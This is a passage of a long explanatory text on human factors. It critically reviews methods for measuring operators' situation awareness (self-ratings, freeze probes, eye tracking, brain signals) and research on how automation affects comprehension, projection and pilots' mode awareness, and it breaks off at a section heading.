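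Timing adds another bias. People usually complete SART when they already know how the task turned out, and those who did well may assume that they understood the situation. This could help explain why SART predicts overall performance weakly but significantly, as Green and colleagues report. Asking directly about the three levels does not seem to solve the problem, since the Mission Awareness Rating Scale, designed for infantry, does this and has not predicted overall performance.

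Self-ratings are still useful for measuring confidence. A controller who knows that she has lost track of the traffic will check her screen or ask for help, while Ben will do neither. If researchers collect ratings and probes together, they can see whether people's confidence is justified. They should not use ratings alone to show that a new system improves awareness, although Green and colleagues found that military testers rely mostly on surveys.

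### How well probes separate the levels

Probes are the only common measure that can give a separate, objective score for each level, but analysts decide which level each probe belongs to, and there is little evidence that the scores represent three distinct things. If they do, people's answers to different comprehension probes should correlate more strongly with each other than with their answers to perception probes. Researchers call this structural validity, and Moens and colleagues found no evidence about it for any probing technique.

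Some experiments suggest that the distinction between perception, comprehension and projection is real. For example, Endsley found in 1995 that people supervising a fully automated system had poorer comprehension than people using partial automation or none. A single score combining all three levels might have made that difference look smaller.

A low score at one level does not necessarily show where the problem began. Ben failed the projection probe, but his mistake was about B's present altitude, and his ability to predict may have been fine. Researchers could look separately at the projection answers of people who had the relevant facts right. This would isolate failures of prediction better but leave fewer answers to analyse.

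The level of awareness a probe measures also depends on the display. If the screen flashes a warning that A and B will come too close in 2.6 minutes, a controller can answer the projection probe by remembering what she read. Her score would rise, and in a sense she would know what was coming, but she would not have worked it out herself and might be unable to if the warning system failed. A researcher who compares the old screen with the new one needs at least some projection probes whose answers appear on neither screen.

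The number of probes limits how precisely researchers can measure one person's awareness. Three freezes with twelve probes each would give about twelve answers for each level of awareness. If a controller can answer 60% of such questions in the long run, her score on twelve will typically be off by about fourteen percentage points. That error is tolerable for comparing groups but too large for deciding that a particular controller is weak at projection. Marking each answer right or wrong also discards how sure she was, which researchers can recover by asking for her predictions as probabilities.

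## Measuring attention with eye tracking

Probes test a person's awareness at only a few moments, whereas an eye tracker records where she looks throughout the task without interrupting her. For example, it could show whether Ben, the controller who wrongly believed that aircraft B had levelled off at 31,000 feet, ever looked at its altitude after it climbed past that height.

### From gaze to perception

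Most eye trackers shine infrared light on the eyes, film them and calculate where on the screen the person is looking. Software divides the recording into fixations, when the eyes stay almost still and take in detail, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. People see sharply only in the centre of their gaze, so an air traffic controller has to move her eyes to read each aircraft's altitude.

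Researchers mark out areas of interest on the display, such as an air traffic controller's radar map and list of clearances. Dwell time is how long a person's gaze stays in an area, and a transition is a move from one area to another. Frequent transitions between an aircraft's altitude and its clearance suggest that the controller is comparing them. Eye trackers also record blinks and pupil size. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also widen in dim light, so researchers have to keep the lighting steady.

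Inferring perception from gaze relies on the eye-mind hypothesis, which holds that people are usually thinking about what they are looking at. However, drivers sometimes hit things that they looked at but failed to see because their attention was elsewhere. A person can also know about something she has not looked at, because she noticed movement at the edge of her vision, heard a colleague mention it or worked it out from her mental model.

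### Where a supervisor ought to look

Eye movements have to be interpreted in relation to the situation. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (De Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) points out that busy eye movements may indicate high awareness in a scene full of relevant objects but distraction in a scene with few.

John Senders proposed a standard in the 1960s for people who watch dials. He borrowed it from the sampling theorem, which says how often one must measure a changing signal to reconstruct it. If the signal has a bandwidth of *W*, meaning that it contains no fluctuations faster than *W* cycles per second, then

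looks needed per second = 2*W*.

In his best-known experiment, six dials had bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles per second. By the rule, an observer has to look at the slowest dial about every 17 seconds and at the fastest almost once a second. Monitoring all six takes 2.4 looks a second, which leaves about 0.42 seconds for each look, including the time to move the eyes.

Senders tested five participants and found that the rate of glances at a dial increased linearly with its bandwidth. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual sampling processes revisited*, repeated the experiment with 86 students and found much the same pattern. The linear relationship shows that people divide their attention roughly as the rule suggests, but not that they make the full 2*W* glances. They may not need to, since someone who only has to notice when a pointer crosses a line can safely ignore the pointer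 while it is far from the line.

The rule also treats every dial as equally important. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues extended it in the SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how much an area stands out, and effort is how far the eyes must travel to reach it. Expectancy is how often it is likely to show something new, which is where bandwidth comes in, and value is how much the information matters to the task. In the model's additive form, each area gets a score:

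score = *s* × salience − *f* × effort + *x* × expectancy + *v* × value.

The letters are weights that the researcher sets. An area's predicted share of looks is its score divided by the total score for all areas. Some versions multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them. The table applies the model to Ben's screen, with invented ratings and every weight equal to 1.

| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Predicted share | Ideal share | Ben's share |
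|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar map | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 70% | 50% | 75% |
| Clearance list | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 20% | 33% | 5% |
| Weather panel | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 17% | 20% |

The full model predicts where people will look. We can calculate where they should look from expectancy and value alone, leaving out salience and effort because a dull panel in a far corner may still matter. The clearance list's ideal share is a third of the looks, but the full model predicts only a fifth, so a designer might move the list closer to the map.

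Researchers can score Ben by adding up the absolute differences between his shares and the ideal ones, then halving the total. The result is 28%, the proportion of his looks he would have to redirect to match the ideal. They could instead correlate the two sets of shares, which gives 0.75. Ben almost never checks the clearances, so a high correlation with the model can hide a serious gap. The ratings are also matters of judgement, and a researcher who adjusts the weights after seeing the data can make almost anyone's gaze look sensible.

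### Scoring gaze against events

Shares of looks do not show when each look happened. Ben would have learned more from one look at B's altitude just after it passed 31,000 feet than from fifty looks before then. De Winter and colleagues therefore used the data from the 86 students to score gaze against particular events. Each student watched six dials in seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. The gaze score was the percentage of crossings for which the student looked at the right dial within half a second of the crossing. The performance score was the percentage for which the student pressed the bar within the same period.

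Students pressed the bar for 60.8% of crossings when they looked at the dial and 28.4% when they did not. The correlation between looking and pressing was 0.31 for individual crossings and 0.78 for students' overall scores, so those who looked at the right moments generally did much better.

The other 39.2% of crossings that students looked at probably include some that they didn't notice, along with any that they noticed but responded to slightly too late. The 28.4% is even weaker evidence that students noticed crossings without looking. One key served all six dials, and crossings came about once a second, so a press meant for one dial could easily count for another.

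After each video, the screen went blank and the students drew where each pointer had been. They put it on the correct side of the threshold 57.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This freeze-probe score correlated at only 0.20 with performance. De Winter and colleagues conclude that eye movements measure awareness more effectively than SAGAT. De Winter's co-authors include Peter Hancock and Neville Stanton, both long-standing critics of Endsley's approach.

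The comparison favours gaze. The gaze score covers the moments at which the students had to respond, so it is close to being part of the performance it predicts. The probe score was also noisy. With 42 answers per student, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points, and the actual figure was 8.6. Most of the differences between students could have been chance, which would keep any correlation low. The pointers also moved at random, so the students had little to understand and no reason to remember positions. The experiment shows that well-timed looks matter in a task that consists of looking, but it is much weaker evidence of how SAGAT would compare in air traffic control.

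### People who watch automation

Drivers of partially automated cars, which steer and control their own speed, are supposed to keep watching the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The gaze analysis used 37 results from 17 samples. With the automation on, drivers' gaze shifted away from areas relevant to driving by 0.51 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73), a medium-sized effect. A test showed no sign of publication bias, but the results varied between studies by more than chance would explain.

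This shift doesn't necessarily mean that drivers were less aware. Vasta and Biondi counted looks at the instrument panel as looks away from driving, but someone supervising automation has good reason to check the instruments. Drivers also looked less at the road and mirrors, by 0.62 standard deviations, which is harder to justify. But in one simulator experiment they included, drivers with automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues to what was about to happen, so automation can also free people to look ahead.

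A person can also stop paying attention while her eyes stay on the display. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to detect this in twelve volunteers who supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its changes followed a rule. The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and the researchers assumed longer waits would make people disengage. They recorded eye movements in the seconds before each change, when nothing important was happening on the screen.

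Ficarella and colleagues' statistical model implies about 10% fewer saccades and slightly longer fixations after the longest wait than after the shortest. Blinks became roughly 60% more frequent between the first and last tenths of the session. They interpret the changes after long waits as disengagement and the increase in blinking as declining vigilance. People responded more slowly after long waits, but their accuracy stayed at about 90%.

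These patterns could one day warn a supervisor that her attention is drifting, but they are still too weak to do so. A program that used eye movements to predict whether a person's next response would be fast or slow was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The analysis also left out changes that volunteers did not respond to, which may be when they were least engaged. Researchers also disagree about what blinks indicate. Vasta and Biondi treat frequent blinking as a sign of heavy workload, while Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, treat it as a sign of attention.

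### Adding signals from the brain

Measuring brain activity might help where gaze doesn't fully show what a person is thinking. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull to track oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 25 articles that compared bodily signals with direct measures of awareness such as SAGAT. Most used eye tracking, and some eye measures correlated with awareness. Results for heart measures were mixed. The EEG studies were consistently positive but too few for a firm conclusion.

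Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tested both brain measures on a set of simplified piloting tasks that NASA developed for research. They recorded EEG from 29 people and fNIRS from 24, with 18 people in both groups. An EEG index of engagement predicted SAGAT scores even after they allowed for workload, difficulty and performance, while fNIRS did not correlate with awareness. When people only monitored the automation, their awareness scores were about half as high as when they did the tasks themselves. EEG distinguished the two conditions with 76% accuracy, but detecting whether someone is doing a task or monitoring it is much easier than detecting what they know. Mica Endsley, who invented SAGAT, is a co-author of the paper.

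Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to predict each level of awareness separately. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) They put six kinds of sensor on 31 people doing a version of the same piloting tasks, and stopped the simulation twelve times to ask questions about all three levels. The table gives the accuracy of their predictions on data they had held back. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

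| Sensors | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | All levels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking alone | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| EEG alone | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Eye tracking and EEG | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| All six sensors | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Surprisingly, eye tracking predicted projection better than perception, which should be the most closely related to gaze. Even these modest figures may be too high. Every participant appeared in both the training and test data, so the models could have learned to recognise people who usually scored well. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so training and test scores sometimes shared answers. The models might do worse with a new person, and Smith and colleagues say the predictions may not yet be useful in real operations.

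The result for projection is particularly doubtful. Shen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, analysed data from what appear to be the same 31 people, but predicted only whether awareness was high or low. Their models beat simple baselines for perception and comprehension, but for projection they did not do significantly better than giving the same answer every time. Projection was the easiest level to predict in one analysis and the hardest in another, so the signals probably contain no clear trace of it.

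### Limits of gaze for comprehension and projection

Gaze data are most useful for ruling out that a person knew something. If Ben never looked at B's altitude after it passed 31,000 feet, and nobody told him, he probably didn't know B was still climbing. If he did look, he may have seen 31,600 and still expected to read 31,000. Gaze transitions between two readings can show that a person had the chance to compare them, but not what she concluded.

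The best evidence of projection in eye movements comes from looks at places where nothing has happened yet. De Winter and colleagues describe a hazard test in which a moped rider is about to pass a sports car with a driver inside and its front wheels turned to the left. Someone who glances at the car may expect it to pull out. Experienced and inexperienced drivers respond differently to such cues, so these looks probably reflect foresight to some extent, but a person might also look at the car because she likes sports cars.

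The students who watched the dials looked more often at the faster pointers, as if they knew which ones would soon need attention. But when asked which dial they would respond to next, they were right only 17.1% of the time, about what guessing among six dials would give. They would probably have done better by always naming the fastest pointer, since it crossed its threshold most often. Their gaze scores had no significant correlation with their predictions, although a correlation would have been hard to detect when almost everyone was guessing.

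Eye tracking does not show what a person expects to happen, even when they look at the right time. Ana and Carla, the other two controllers, both foresaw the conflict but expected it at different times. To find out that only Ana was right, a researcher would have to ask them when they expected the conflict, because they could have looked at the same two aircraft for the same length of time.

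## How automation weakens comprehension and projection

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published an influential experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty people have in taking over from automation. They attributed it partly to lost skill and partly to lost awareness, and gave three reasons why automation might reduce awareness: people monitor a reliable machine less, they watch instead of acting, and the machine changes the feedback they receive. In each case a person might still read the display correctly but not understand what it means or foresee what will happen next.

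### Less monitoring of reliable machines

Someone with several jobs will sensibly spend less time on the one that a machine does well, but may then miss the machine's mistakes. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the first experiment to demonstrate this, which Raja Parasuraman and colleagues ran in 1993. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered, managed the fuel and watched for engine malfunctions. They detected over 70% of the malfunctions when they did all three jobs by hand. When automation watched the engines and they only had to catch what it missed, they detected far fewer. The decline disappeared when supervising the automation was their only job, so competing demands on attention seem to have mattered more than automation alone.

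People also look at the raw sources of information less often when automation is on. This reduced monitoring could weaken comprehension while sparing perception. The researcher with the overnight pipeline will still notice a red warning or the average accuracy at the top of the report, because both stand out. She is more likely to skip the logs, which she would need to judge whether the average is misleading. However, most of the evidence for this first route concerns failures that people did not notice at all, so reduced monitoring probably harms perception too.

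People do not necessarily use the attention they save for anything useful. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler asked pilots in a simulator what they were thinking about as they approached an airport. At higher levels of automation, when the pilots did not need to interact with the system, they were more inclined to think about unrelated matters than to plan the rest of the flight. A pilot who is not planning could still know her altitude but not what she would need to do in five minutes. However, Casner and Schooler recorded what pilots thought about and did not test their predictions, and such a pilot may still predict correctly when asked.

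Studies of reading suggest how a lapse in attention might grow into a failure of comprehension. People whose minds wander while reading understand less of the text. According to a model that Gouraud and colleagues cite, they take in the words only superficially and so build a poorer picture of what is going on. The text then holds their attention less well, which makes the picture poorer still. A supervisor reading a long automated report might go through the same cycle, although monitoring a control panel is very different from reading a novel.

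### From acting to watching

To choose an action, people have to compare the options, and doing so gives them an understanding of the situation. A related finding in psychology is the generation effect, in which people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it.

*Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) includes a problem that shows what a passive decision-maker could miss. A driver is running late and can afford only four gallons of fuel. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, offers three routes, each with a probability that it is the best choice.

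| Route | Fuel needed | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 4.2 gallons | 2 hours 10 minutes | 25% |
| Two-lane highway | 3.2 gallons | 2 hours 30 minutes | 63% |
| One-lane main road | 3.0 gallons | 3 hours 5 minutes | 12% |

A driver who compares the routes herself rules out the freeway because it needs too much fuel, and the main road because it would save only a fifth of a gallon and take 35 minutes longer. Another driver reads the same table, sees 63% and takes the highway. Both could correctly report the fuel needed for each route, so a perception probe would not distinguish them. But if a friend offers them half a gallon, the first driver knows at once that the freeway is now possible and would save twenty minutes, while the second has to start the comparison she skipped.

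This can happen even to an attentive supervisor. She could read every line of the pipeline's report and still treat its choice of the next experiment as just another fact. She would know which experiment was coming, but not which results would have led the pipeline to choose a different one.

### Feedback that the machine absorbs or hides

Automation can also remove the evidence that a person would have used to understand the situation, even if she is paying close attention. In their 1993 report, Endsley and Kiris raised this concern about expert systems that take data directly from an aircraft's sensors. Pilots used to know which sensor had produced a reading and what errors that sensor tended to make. An expert system combines the readings before the pilot sees them, so a recommendation based on poor data can look like one based on good data.

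They tested ways of giving some of this information back. Forty-five Air Force pilots and 45 students made decisions with advice from a simulated expert system, which showed its confidence as a percentage, as a bar, as a rank, as high, medium or low, or not at all. Both groups decided fastest when confidence was shown as high, medium or low. Speed is a doubtful measure of understanding, though. An earlier study by Selcon found that when the options had similar probabilities, people who saw the probabilities took longer to decide than people who did not, perhaps because they realised how close the options were.

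A machine can also hide feedback by correcting a problem as it develops. Suppose the pipeline restarts any run that crashes. Each morning the researcher correctly sees that all forty runs have completed. But a disk is failing, and the pipeline restarted two of the runs on Monday, five on Tuesday and eleven on Wednesday. Her perception of the display is accurate, but she does not understand the state of the system and has no basis for predicting that it will soon stop. If she had been restarting the runs herself, she would have noticed that crashes were becoming more frequent. Pilots face a related difficulty, mode confusion, when they misjudge what an autopilot is set to do.

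### When the expert system failed

The 1995 experiment is valuable because Endsley and Kiris measured each level of awareness separately. They gave people a car navigation task like the one above, with help from an expert system, and compared five levels of control.

| Level of control | What the expert system did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Chose and acted |
| Decision support | Recommended an option | Chose and acted |
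| Consensual | Chose an option and carried it out with consent | Agreed or refused |
| Monitored | Chose and acted unless stopped | Could veto the choice |
| Full automation | Chose and acted | Watched |

Endsley and Kiris used probes to find out what participants knew. Then the expert system failed, and they all had to make the decisions without it.

People knew the basic facts about as well with automation as without it, but their comprehension was worse, and more so with full automation than with partial. They also took longer to make decisions after the automation failed, with the longest delay after full automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause.

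That conclusion is reasonable, because people who had stopped paying attention should have known fewer of the facts. The experiment is the clearest evidence that automation can harm comprehension without harming perception.

The link between comprehension and recovery is less certain. Full automation reduced comprehension and slowed later decisions, but people who had not been comparing routes may have been slow because they were out of practice, however well they understood the situation. The task was also a series of written problems with a few options each, so the results may not apply to a chemical plant operator, whose situation keeps changing while she thinks.

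### When automating decisions helped

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people's situation awareness improved when a machine made the decisions. This conflicts with the idea that people understand a situation by making decisions about it, which implies that automating decisions should always reduce awareness. Thirty participants performed a dynamic control task with four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each level of automation assigned these functions differently to the person, the computer or both, and the automation failed several times during the study.

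When the computer selected the option, awareness was higher and workload lower, but performance was only slightly better. Automating the implementation of actions improved performance most while the automation worked, but people recovered less well when it failed.

The two experiments may have produced different results because their tasks gave people different uses for the attention they saved. The navigation task involved little thought beyond the decision, while in the control task a person relieved of choosing could watch a changing situation more closely. This explanation fits the lower workload, but the experiment did not test it directly. The results also show that automation affected awareness and recovery differently, since automating implementation, not selection, mattered most for recovery.

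Kaber and Endsley revisited the question in 2004 and added a second variable, how long the computer controls the task before handing it back. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, an earlier study of the same two variables, explains that researchers became interested in intermediate levels as a way to keep both person and computer involved. In the 2004 experiment, awareness was highest at intermediate levels, but performance did not improve with it. By then, automation had reduced comprehension in one experiment, automated selection had raised awareness in another, and intermediate levels had done best in a third.

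### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments to test what they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that "the higher they are, the farther they fall". The more a machine does, the better people should perform while it works and the worse they should perform when it fails.

They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, then ranked the results. To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of systems:

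τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

*C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated system has the higher score, and *D* is the number in which it has the lower score. For example, an experiment that compares four systems has six pairs. If awareness is lower with the more automated system in five pairs and higher in one, τ is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. The formula needs an adjustment for ties, which were common because Onnasch and colleagues counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They calculated τ for each experiment and averaged the results.

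| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The benefit of automation in routine conditions is fairly well established, but the loss of awareness is much less certain. Five of the eleven experiments found lower awareness with more automation, four found no effect, and two found higher awareness (Endsley and Kaber, 1999; Kaber and Endsley, 2004).

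A one-tailed test can detect only a fall in awareness, although those two studies had shown that it can rise. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .10. The one-tailed value is itself closer to .050 than to .049 when recalculated from the eleven published correlations. One of the eleven experiments, which was still unpublished, had a correlation of −1. Without it, the average correlation falls to −.22, with a one-tailed p of about .10. Onnasch and colleagues advise caution about the awareness result because statistical power was low.

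Their measure of awareness is a bigger problem. They combined SAGAT scores, self-ratings and errors, such as following the automation's wrong advice, into one ranking per experiment. This pools all three levels, so the −.294 could reflect worse perception, comprehension or projection, or some mixture. Counting errors also brings back the circularity that critics complain about, because it infers poor awareness from poor performance. People working without automation cannot follow its bad advice, so counting these errors might make manual work look better even if automation had no effect on what people know.

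The method is also badly suited to testing whether an intermediate degree of automation is best. Tau measures how consistently awareness rises or falls as automation increases, so if awareness peaked in the middle, the rise and the fall would tend to cancel out. Kaber and Endsley's 2004 result became a modest positive correlation of .258, which hides the peak. Onnasch and colleagues doubt the simple rule that medium automation is best. They may be right, but their awareness correlations are weak evidence against that rule.

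Onnasch and colleagues' most widely useful finding might be the boundary between analysing information and selecting actions. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation with routine performance rose to .68, and the correlation with performance after a failure was −.90. The researchers suggest that people who still choose their own actions keep enough awareness to take over, and they advise designers to keep operators involved in choosing and implementing actions if recovery from failure is a serious concern.

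This advice has less support than −.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments appear to have contributed to that figure, with correlations of −.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey co-wrote both. The meta-analysis includes awareness results for three of the six, of which one found a clear decline (−.71) and two found no effect. Crossing the boundary may well make recovery harder, but these experiments don't show that it does so by reducing awareness. Most of the 18 experiments tested students, and later work in full-scale plant simulators has challenged the lumberjack effect among professional operators.

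### Drivers with attention to spare

Research on driving helps explain why automation raises awareness in some experiments and lowers it in others. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (2014), De Winter, Happee and colleagues compared ordinary driving with two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. In what they call highly automated driving, the system controls both speed and steering.

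De Winter and colleagues could carry out a proper meta-analysis only for workload. Across 32 studies, drivers rated their workload at 43.5% of the maximum when driving manually, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% with high automation. In a further comparison, highly automated drivers completed more than two and a half times as many tasks on an in-car screen as manual drivers did. High automation therefore freed far more attention than adaptive cruise control, which freed only a little. For awareness, they reviewed individual studies instead.

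| Automation | What researchers measured | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | SAGAT score, 9 drivers per group | 68% | 83% |
| Cruise control | SAGAT score, follow-up study | 52% | 77% |
| Cruise control | Drivers who remembered at least one of four road signs | 14 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| High automation | Objects that military drivers spotted when asked to look for them | 39% | 47% |
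| High automation | Drivers doing other visual tasks who spotted sheep or police cars at the roadside | 77% | 63% |

De Winter and colleagues conclude that both kinds of automation can improve awareness if drivers are motivated or instructed to look for things around them, but that awareness gets worse if drivers take up other tasks. This conclusion is plausible, but the studies are few and uneven. The last comparison in the table involved only six drivers, and the military drivers, unlike most commuters, were following a convoy and had orders to spot targets.

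Drivers outside the laboratory don't always use the spare attention for the road. In one European field trial, drivers using adaptive cruise control were about three times as likely as manual drivers to do something else, such as read a map. In an American trial with 66 drivers, those using adaptive cruise control did other things 19% of the time, the same as manual drivers. The effect of automation on awareness therefore depends partly on what else a person could do and how much she wants to do it.

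The same could be true of the researcher with the pipeline. If it saves her three hours of coding and she spends one of them reading logs, she may understand the experiments better than when she did everything herself. But she will probably understand each pipeline less well if she uses the time to start four more.

### Separating comprehension and projection from perception

Most of the driving results are about perception. Spotting a target or a police car shows that a driver noticed something, and recalling a road sign shows only that the driver also remembered it. SAGAT can cover all three levels, but a total of 83% doesn't show whether drivers became better at predicting what other cars would do. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 result also covers awareness as a whole.

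The evidence that automation harms comprehension is stronger, but it still depends heavily on Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment. Gouraud and colleagues also cite work by Carmody and Gluckman, who found large losses of understanding at higher levels of automation when the task was complex. These studies make the effect credible, but they do not establish how large it is or whether it would appear in a supervisor with years of experience and a strong interest in the result.

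There is a good theoretical argument that automation weakens projection, but very little direct evidence. A person who doesn't understand the present state of a system should find it hard to predict the next one, and Casner and Schooler's pilots did spend less time thinking ahead. But none of the main results in these experiments compares the accuracy of people's predictions with and without automation. Slow recovery after a failure doesn't show that prediction was poor, because a supervisor might have foreseen the fault but forgotten which button to press.

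## Automation surprises and displays that show reasons and next steps

Airline pilots who moved to highly automated aircraft in the 1980s often found them puzzling. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. (In a glass cockpit, computer screens replace most of the dials.) The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, quote Wiener on the three questions people asked most in these cockpits: What is it doing? Why did it do that? What will it do next?

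The questions correspond only roughly to perception, comprehension and projection. To know what an autopilot is doing, a pilot may have to combine a mode label on one screen with a target altitude on a panel and a speed limit several pages deep in a keyboard unit, which already takes comprehension. "Why did it do that?" is about a cause inside the machine, whereas comprehension in Endsley's sense means understanding what the facts imply for one's goals. A pilot might know why the aircraft has slowed down without realising that she will now arrive too late to land before a storm. The last question is about the machine alone, while projection also covers the weather, other aircraft and the ground.

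In her 2000 talk *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley ends her version of the list differently. Her pilots ask what the automation is doing and why, then remark, "Well I've never seen that before!" An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its supervisor did not expect. It is therefore evidence that the supervisor failed to project what the system would do, but failures the supervisor never notices go unreported.

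About 55% of the pilots Wiener surveyed who had more than a year on the 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them, but only about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. At least a third of these experienced pilots were therefore still being surprised without reporting a gap in their knowledge.

### Modes that change without a command

Most of the surprises Sarter and Woods studied involved the flight management system, which can fly an aircraft along a programmed route from take-off to landing. It has many modes, which are settings that determine how it behaves and what a pilot's input means. Pilots could change altitude in at least five ways, each with its own rules.

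A person makes a mode error when she does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. Psychologists first described this in simple devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user acts. A flight management system also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or flies too slowly to be safe. Sarter and Woods therefore define mode awareness as the ability to track and anticipate the behaviour of an automated system. A pilot can lose mode awareness without touching the controls, and her mistake may then be a failure to intervene.

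Researchers sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, asking for detailed accounts of surprises, and received 135 replies. The table gives some of the categories.

| What pilots described | Reports |
|---|---|
| The computer rejected data they typed in | 54 |
| They could not follow how the system planned or flew a descent | 38 |
| The system changed mode without a command | 28 |
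| They did not understand a mode they rarely used | 14 |
| They lost track of which target values were active | 10 |
| They did not know what still worked after a partial failure | 3 |

The data-entry problems occurred because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. The response rate was 15%, so the counts are better evidence of the variety of surprises than of how common each one is.

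In one report, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the 31,000 feet in their flight plan. They did, but left 31,000 in the computer as their cruising altitude. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to regain the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed. The crew had trouble with each of Wiener's questions in turn, all because the computer still held a cruising altitude that had been correct about an hour earlier.

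Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews during fifteen training sessions for the same aircraft. The pilots soon learned recipes for standard tasks, but in the later sessions they still did not fully understand how the parts of the system worked together. Some could describe what the automatic throttle did in a normal take-off but could not apply that knowledge to an abandoned one.

### Asking pilots what the autopilot will do

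Sarter and Woods then had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in glass-cockpit aircraft, and the other six were finishing their training. The researchers built the flight around the problems they had already found and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods without stopping the simulation.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The unusual situations were much harder.

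| Task or question | How the twenty pilots did |
|---|---|
| Abandon the take-off at 40 knots | 4 disconnected the automatic throttle at once |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
| Say when the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 gave the altitude and 8 knew only that it depended on altitude |
| Leave the automatic approach mode late in the approach | 3 knew all three methods and 7 knew none |

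In the abandoned take-off, the automatic throttle drives the levers towards take-off power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back before then without disconnecting the automatic throttle, they will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection. When the researchers asked about it directly, three realised their mistake, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. One of the four who got it right thought disconnecting the throttle was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise, so his correct action didn't show that he understood the system.

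The researchers also switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The cockpit indicated this failure by removing symbols from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Eye-tracking data alone would have suggested that they were paying attention.

Most experiments on automation and awareness don't ask direct questions about prediction, as this study did. But it had no comparison group flying without the automation, so the results can't show that automation made anyone's predictions worse. The researchers also chose tasks they expected to cause trouble, so the failure rate of sixteen out of twenty doesn't measure how often pilots mishandle real take-offs. Some of the questions tested the pilots' mental models more than their awareness, since the altitude at which a mode becomes available is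 the same on every flight. Even so, a pilot who doesn't know that altitude can't predict when the mode will become available.

Line experience helped less than one might expect, as the two groups differed substantially on only three tasks. In one, participants had to say what happens if a pilot demands too steep a climb. The system abandons the chosen rate of climb to protect the airspeed, but all six trainees and five of the fourteen experienced pilots got this wrong. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots stay overconfident because they can work around what they don't understand by keeping to a few familiar modes. Situations that would reveal the gaps in their knowledge seldom occur, and when they do, poor displays may not show why the system acted as it did.

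### Strasbourg and Bangalore

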